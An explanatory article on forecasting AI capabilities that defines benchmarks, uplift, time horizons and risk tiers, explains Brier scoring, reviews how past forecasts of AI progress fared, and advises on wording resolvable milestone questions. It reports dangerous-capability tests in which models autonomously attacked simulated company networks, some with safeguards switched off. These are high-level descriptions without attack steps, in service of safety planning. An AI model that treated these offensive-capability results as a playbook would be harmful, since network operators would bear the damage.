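# Forecasting AI Capabilities: Why Current Methods Are Weak and How to Build Structured Forecasts of Capability Milestones

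## What a capability forecast is and what it is for

A capability forecast gives probabilities for when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do a specified task, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help or guiding a beginner through laboratory work on a pathogen. Developers can use these forecasts to decide how early to start work on safeguards, governments to decide when a rule must be ready, and people who run networks or laboratories to decide how urgently to protect them.

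Developers and lawmakers need forecasts because tests for dangerous capabilities come too late to leave time to prepare. Safeguards against misuse, security strong enough to stop thieves copying a model, and legislation all take months or years to put in place. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a test for a specific worrying skill takes between a few days and a couple of weeks once the testers have the candidate model. A developer who starts preparing only after a test finds the skill must either hold the model back or release it without adequate protection.

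The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A forecast quantifies the risk of waiting by estimating the chance that the capability arrives before the protection does, but it does not remove the dilemma.

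### Testing an existing model and forecasting a future one

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes testing an existing model from predicting what a future model will do. Discussions of AI risk often conflate the two. Testers can interact directly with an existing model, but they can only infer a future model's behavior from the models they have.

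Even for an existing model, a test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that completes a task has the capability, but if it fails, the testers may just not have found the right way to use it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw in a 2024 test. When other researchers gave the same model better "scaffolding" (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

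To predict what the next model will be able to do, developers' safety policies have often relied on precursors, which are easier capabilities that should appear first and leave a buffer of time before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that this assumes both that measurable precursors exist and that testers will notice them in time. The dangerous capability may follow the precursor before the next test is run, or one cause, such as a better method of drawing out a model's abilities, may produce both together.

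Recent cyber tests give some support to each side. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network named The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes that network as small and weakly defended. About eight months later AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. The first attack was a precursor that gave some warning of the second, but earlier results on Zero Energy itself gave none. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, on a test that AISI had expected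 to remain unbeaten through 2026.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that precursors cannot guarantee safety. But their argument is weaker against a forecast that gives only a probability, because a 30% chance that a capability will arrive within a year can be enough reason to begin work.

### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models with each other and over time. CyScenarioBench, for example, tests whether a model can carry a cyberattack through, from planning it to recovering from setbacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test report by the security company Irregular, found that the average success rate on this benchmark rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

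A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. It can be a benchmark, a simulation, or an experiment with human participants. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful to forecasters because it shows progress even in models that never finish.

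*Uplift* is how much more a person can accomplish with a model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a study design in which one group of biology novices attempts a laboratory task with AI help and a control group attempts it with ordinary online resources. If 45% of the first group and 30% of the second succeeded, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. A model can answer many biology questions correctly and still give little uplift if novices fail because they mishandle equipment.

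The *time horizon* puts tasks of different kinds on one scale, the time a human expert needs for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR, a non-profit evaluation group, put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at nearly five hours in December 2025. That figure is how long the tasks would take a professional, not how long the model worked. The horizon at 80% success is shorter, so any quoted figure should include the success rate.

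A *capability milestone* is a level of ability defined precisely enough for outsiders to agree on whether and when a model reached it. Zero Energy provides an example. The models started with network access but no login credentials for the network's Windows domains, and had to take administrative control of its research section by recovering a particular account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, no human or AI defenders responded, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Because of these conditions, people could dispute whether the result fulfilled a forecast that said only "a model breaks into a hardened company network."

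A *risk tier* is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, that triggers stronger safeguards. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest cyber tier, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this level out, so it scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, so a tier usually needs further definition before anyone can forecast it.

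Much of the public evidence about tiers comes from the *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reports how the model's answers to questions on bioweapons knowledge compare with those of people with different levels of expertise.

### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest forecast is one probability for one event by one date, such as a 70% chance that a model reaches a given milestone by the end of 2027. A fuller forecast is a probability distribution over all the dates when the model might reach the milestone, or over all the scores a model might get on a benchmark at a fixed date.

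Probabilities for several dates are more useful for planning than a single date. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving within one year, 50% within three years and 85% within eight, with the remaining 15% for later or never. The headline figure would be the median, three years. If a safeguard takes a year to build, a developer who starts today has a 20% chance of being late. One who treats the median as the deadline and starts in two years has a 50% chance of being late.

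One event is not enough to judge a probability forecast, because an outcome with a 20% chance should still happen one time in five. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance will happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative about any particular question. Someone who knows that half of all questions of a certain kind resolve "yes" can achieve this by answering 50% every time.

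The Brier score picks up the difference. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

If an event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

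Suppose two forecasters answer the same ten questions, five of which resolve "yes". The first says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The second says 80% on five questions, four of which resolve "yes", and 20% on the other five, one of which does. Both are calibrated, but the second scores 0.04 on eight questions and 0.64 on two, for a better average of 0.16. The improvement comes entirely from distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

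Squaring the error also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

### Three families of method

A forecaster can estimate a probability by fitting a curve to past results and extending it. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a horizon of five hours would take three doublings, or 21 months, to reach the forty hours of a working week. At one doubling every four months, it would take a year. AISI keeps a similar series for cyber tasks at 80% success. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from eight the previous November, according to Help Net Security's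 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The method is useful because anyone can check the data and repeat the calculation, but it assumes that the trend will continue. It also assumes that the measured ability tracks the one people fear, even though completing long software tasks is different from breaking into computer systems.

Where no such series exists, forecasters collect judgements. They may survey AI researchers, pool the predictions of a large crowd, run a market in which people bet on the outcome, or ask superforecasters, who are chosen for their highly accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. People can consider evidence that no curve contains, such as a new training technique or a shortage of chips, but their answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming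 humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for an even chance of the full automation of labour was 2116, as Sarma and colleagues report. The 69-year gap is hard to explain by any real difference between the events, because the two descriptions are so similar.

Other forecasters model the inputs to AI progress, mainly computing power. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a system with a given capability, project how much will be available each year, and find the date when the available amount exceeds the requirement. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which bases the requirement on estimates of the computation done by the human brain. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Forecasters who build such models must state every assumption,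 but the assumptions are very uncertain. The computation used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If it kept growing fivefold a year, a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement would move the date by a little over four years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same error would move it by 17 years.

In practice forecasters mix these methods. An input model needs trends to feed it, and someone has to judge whether a trend will last.

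### Who makes capability forecasts

A fairly small group of organisations produces most of the public forecasts and the data behind them:

- The Forecasting Research Institute runs surveys and tournaments with experts and superforecasters, including a standing panel on AI that it questions repeatedly.
- Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks computing power, benchmark results and the efficiency of training methods, and builds models from them.
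- METR measures time horizons and tests how well models work on their own.
- Metaculus is a public platform that collects probabilities from many forecasters and combines them into a community prediction.
- AI Digest publishes explainers on AI progress and runs surveys in which members of the public predict benchmark scores and other indicators.
- The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios, of which *AI 2027* is the best known, and maintains a quantitative model of AI timelines.
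- Government institutes mainly test models, and supply results on which others base forecasts. AISI, founded in 2023, examined more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with which it jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the model Kimi K3 in 2026.

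## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Since 2021, several groups have collected dated, numerical predictions about AI and scored them. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started one of the earliest contests in August 2021. It asked forecasters to predict the best scores that models would reach on several benchmarks over the next four years. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, but the best model scored about 50%. Steinhardt checked the forecasts against events in 2022 and 2023, and other groups have since tested more kinds of forecaster on a wider range of questions.

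### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had an answer by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

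Four of those answers concern what AI models achieved. Three are scores on benchmarks: MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The other is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened:

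| Observed outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they too thought each outcome less likely than not.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology cannot explain their AI forecasts. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

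Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

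Predicting "no change" scored well because many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. That does not make it a good rule for AI, and it would have missed all four outcomes in the table. Extending the trend line is a stronger baseline, and a forecaster needs a reason to depart from it.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

The tournament's participants were forecasting up to three years ahead in a field that many of them did not follow closely. AI Digest asked a more interested group easier questions, about the end of 2025. Its survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

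AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample of any group. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73% who reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

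Five of the questions were about benchmarks:

- RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 that of human experts.
- SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real software problems in the programming language Python.
- Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.
- OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.
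- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

Respondents could also give an 80% range for each quantity, meaning a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Between 111 and 149 people gave a valid range on each question, and the last column of the table shows the share of those ranges that contained the outcome.

| Quantity | Value at time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing outcome |
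|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

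The forecasts did well overall, though they clearly failed on revenue. On average across the seven quantities, the ranges contained the outcome about 77% of the time, close to the intended 80%.

Some of the close matches were partly luck, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. As *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out, the typical forecast made before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 percentage points below the final outcome, and the median from after it was about 10 points above. Pooling the two groups gave 40%, almost exactly right, because their errors were in opposite directions.

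The match between forecast and outcome on RE-Bench is also less certain than it appears, because the outcome comes from running one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Only a few dozen people explained their answers, so the reasons for the error are partly guesswork. Some forecasters seem to have relied on how hard the tasks sounded instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Others expected developers not to publish high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions invites scrutiny.

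### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, a forecast closer to what a safety planner needs. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas under the framework it adopted in 2023.

| Risk area | Change asked about | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
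| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category |

The three answered questions give Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The forecasters showed no skill on these questions, which covered the subject where a forecast would have been most useful, but three questions are too few to show that they had none.

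The error came from the biological question. A model could reach "high" either by helping an expert devise a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that truly new threats would be hard for a model, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they gave too little weight to the second criterion, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts badly underestimated uplift, although forecasters overestimated it in a later laboratory trial with novices.

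### The monthly expert panel

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, the same people answer new questions every month and sometimes repeat an old one. This makes it possible to check whether forecasters learn from their errors, which a single survey cannot show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts made up of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

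For most quantities, the panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts instead of a single number. They think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below their 25th percentile, and the other two percentiles work the same way. Murphy and colleagues used these answers to measure where the spread in the forecasts comes from. About half is uncertainty within each expert's own answer and half is disagreement between experts, so a headline about what "the median expert expects" leaves out both.

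Several of the panel's forecasts have already proved wrong. In 2025 the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP panelist, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

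AI systems reached the panel's forecasts even sooner on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%.

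Whichever figure is right, the test is small. A reader of the Institute's report pointed out that it had 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two of the 15. That was too low, but on a test this small, a difference of a few problems can determine whether a forecast looks like a bad miss or a fair guess.

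When the panelists' survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR's longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes. Similarly, Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of the 50% horizon already looked too conservative by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

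The panelists have raised their estimates of AI's impact somewhat. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a level 7 "technology of the decade" and electricity is a level 8 "technology of the century". Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, which is consistent with their larger errors in the 2022 tournament.

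In a much-quoted LEAP forecast, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the average panelist in 2030 would choose the "rapid" scenario, out of three, as the closest match to the world. In that scenario, AI outperforms any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, objected that the 23% figure is not the chance that the scenario comes true. The world can resemble "rapid" more than "moderate" without containing everything in the description.

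### When AI would solve a famous open problem

The largest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts ran the fourth round of a survey that dates back to 2016. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts asked when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

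On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, writes that as many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is the best-known of the seven problems. These results came less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before its median date.

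The Riemann proof makes forecasts about it unusually easy to score, and few capability questions will ever resolve as clearly. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checking programs had accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the result.

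The researchers' median of 2054 still allowed some chance of success by 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about 4% for the first two years. Other forecasters asked about the Millennium problems were not much closer. The LEAP experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Their median for 2040 was 60%, though Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027. One outcome doesn't prove any of these forecasters wrong, but it should greatly raise our confidence in the few who gave it a high probability, relative to the others.

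Mathematicians had not expected it either, so knowing the subject was evidently not enough to predict it. In October OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step toward the full hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) quotes Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford on that earlier result: "I never thought I'd see that proved in my lifetime".

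The same surveys are better known for asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio, researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) puts the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys at 13 years rather than 12.) AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the methods changed little between rounds, so changes of method are unlikely to account for the shift. Nobody can score these dates yet, but forecasters who keep revising in the same direction have probably been revising too slowly.

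The odd gap between the answers to two nearly identical questions also persisted in the 2024 survey. The median date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for machines that outperform people at every task.

In mathematics, at least, the survey respondents greatly underestimated progress, although critics usually suspect such surveys of being too optimistic. Sarma and colleagues, for example, warn that they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. A different sampling bias may have mattered more. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds people to invite.

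### Which way the errors ran

Most of the misses on capability were underestimates. The main exception is SWE-Bench Verified, where the median forecast was seven points too high. Todd reads the record as showing that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that someone who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But those were mostly informal remarks, and scoring them takes a lot of interpretation.

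Forecasters also underestimated revenue, and by a wider margin. The AI Digest respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, but predicted only about half of the revenue that three companies had at the end of 2025. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, although overall progress has been only about 70–90% as fast as in its scenario. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

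Forecasters overestimated how much public concern would grow. The share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem barely moved in 2025, while the median AI Digest forecast was that it would rise at least fourfold. Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to push it above 5%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number, so this error may be weaker evidence than the others of how people think. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, which Todd counts as correct.

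Correcting every forecast on the assumption that forecasters underestimate AI would therefore be too crude. Forecasters did underestimate test scores and sales, but the same correction would have made forecasts of public opinion worse. For dangerous capabilities, the evidence is thin and mixed.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Progress on many measures sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Todd often placed forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend held, so forecasts made this way were too low on every measure.

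The median LEAP expert forecast for the time horizon at the end of December 2026 was 3.4 hours. That is about what the 1.5-hour horizon of 20 April would have reached by doubling every seven months, as METR's series did between 2019 and 2025. Doubling every four months would have produced a horizon of 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6 hours. The match with the slower trend does not prove that the panelists did this calculation, but it suggests that many of them gave the faster trend little weight.

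Using an out-of-date starting point lowered this forecast about as much as using the slow trend instead of the fast one. Starting from METR's new result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, even the slow trend reaches about 6.7 hours by the end of the year. One model can be unusually good for its date, so a forecaster should be wary of building the whole jump into the forecast, but ignoring the jump is worse.

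Outdated figures also explain part of the revenue error. The $4.7 billion starting figure that AI Digest gave respondents included an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion. Some respondents' explanations suggest they tripled the starting figure instead, which would give $19 billion. Current data would therefore have closed between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap between the median forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap remained because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which hardly anyone foresaw.

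The explanation does not hold for SWE-Bench Verified. Some respondents reasoned from a score of 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%, which should have lowered the median forecast, but the median was still too high.

Todd's other explanation is that people read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. A reader who thinks in percentage points sees a two-point gain and expects another two. This fits LiveCodeBench Pro, and FrontierMath before o3, where models started near zero and forecasters expected little improvement.

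A benchmark score cannot keep doubling near the top of the scale, since twice 60% is already more than 100%. A common remedy is to forecast the odds of success, the ratio of tasks passed to tasks failed, which can keep doubling as the score approaches 100%. But the odds grew at very different rates on the AI Digest benchmarks during 2025. They rose about 1.7-fold on SWE-Bench Verified (counting from o3's score) and more than eightfold on both Cybench and OSWorld. On FrontierMath they rose 34-fold counting from the score before o3, but only about twofold counting from the score after it. A forecaster using odds would have avoided predicting scores above 100%, but still would not have known which growth rate to expect.

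These explanations don't account well for the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025. Most superforecasters earned the title on questions about world events, where expecting things to stay as they are is usually wise, and they plausibly carried that habit into forecasting AI.

### How far the record can be trusted

Counting each miss separately exaggerates the evidence against the superforecasters, because the questions were not independent. Multiplying their probabilities for the four AI outcomes in the tournament gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be damning if each outcome had its own cause. But language models that reason better will do better on MATH, on MMLU and at the Olympiad. If the least likely outcome guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3%.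 The superforecasters were still wrong, but perhaps only about the pace of language models rather than about four separate things. Epoch AI likewise notes that scores on the five AI Digest benchmarks tend to rise together.

Scoring forecasts before their end dates also biases the results. A forecast that FrontierMath will reach 75% by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030 is over. Any early review of long-range forecasts will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the full set is balanced. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions ended on the same date, and its benchmark forecasts look much better than LEAP's.

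All of these forecasts also cover one period, from 2021 to 2026, in which investment and computing power grew very fast, with no slowdown. Someone who always predicted rapid progress would have scored well throughout, so a good score doesn't show that a forecaster could predict a slowdown.

Accuracy over a year or two also does not show whose longer-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the resolved questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. The 2022 tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence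 exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

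## Choosing a milestone and writing the question

Several of the forecasts above were hard to score because of the wording of their questions. Before wording a question, a forecaster should work out which decision the forecast is for, then which harm or threshold matters to that decision, and then what observable event would show that AI had reached the threshold. Even a precisely worded question won't help the decision-maker if it is about the wrong event.

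### From a decision to a question

Suppose in April 2026 the head of security at a medium-sized British company is deciding whether to start a year-long programme of replacing old systems and locking down administrator accounts. The harm to avoid is an attacker taking over the company's network with a model's help. The threshold is reached when a model can do most of that work itself, so attackers no longer need rare skills. Nobody can observe this directly until attackers have crossed the threshold, so the forecaster needs an earlier, public sign, such as a model taking over a realistic simulated network.

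The sign to look for may depend on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what users could do with its safeguards on. The head of security also has to consider models whose safeguards attackers have removed.

The forecaster then fixes the conditions of the test and the resolution criteria, the written rule for settling the question:

- The version of the test. AI Digest tied its Cybench question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper, in case the benchmark's maintainers changed them.
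- The tools. On FrontierMath a model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.
- The spending limit. FrontierMath ends an attempt at one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes attempts of up to 100 million tokens on simulated networks, with the model still improving at that limit.
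- The success rate and the number of attempts. AI Digest accepted only single attempts on SWE-Bench Verified, because working programmers can't check several answers against hidden tests and keep the best. In May 2025 it declined to count o3's reported 71.7%, which it took to be the best of five attempts.
- The deadline, and whether it applies to the test or to the publication of the result.
- The source that settles the question, and a judge who decides when the source is unclear.

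The question should also give the best result so far. AI Digest told its respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%.

### Four kinds of milestone

| Milestone | Example | How clearly it resolves | How closely it bears on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A model scores 90% on Cybench | Very clearly, if the question fixes the version and settings | Weakly, because the tasks test separate skills |
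| Success in a realistic exercise | A model takes over a simulated company network | Fairly clearly, but many conditions need defining | More closely, though a simulation omits much of a real network |
| Developer's declaration | OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk | Clearly if the developer uses the expected words, but it may hedge or change its categories | Directly for safeguards that depend on the rating, less directly for harm |
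| Real-world event | An AI agent shuts down a hospital's network | Often poorly, because investigators may not learn what the AI did | Most closely, but the harm has already happened |

The clearest milestones are often the least relevant. AISI gave up some clarity when it changed its tests. It had relied on public hacking puzzles, in which a model exploits a flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these puzzles were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI therefore began to build "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The two kinds of test can give quite different impressions of the same model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, but took over The Last Ones, the small and weakly defended range,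 in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Developers' declarations can be unclear even when a tier has a written definition. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. A judge deciding whether OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" would have to decide whether that statement was enough. The question writer could specify in advance that such a statement counts if OpenAI applies the safeguards for that tier, but forecasters would still be predicting how cautious the company will be as well as what the model can do.

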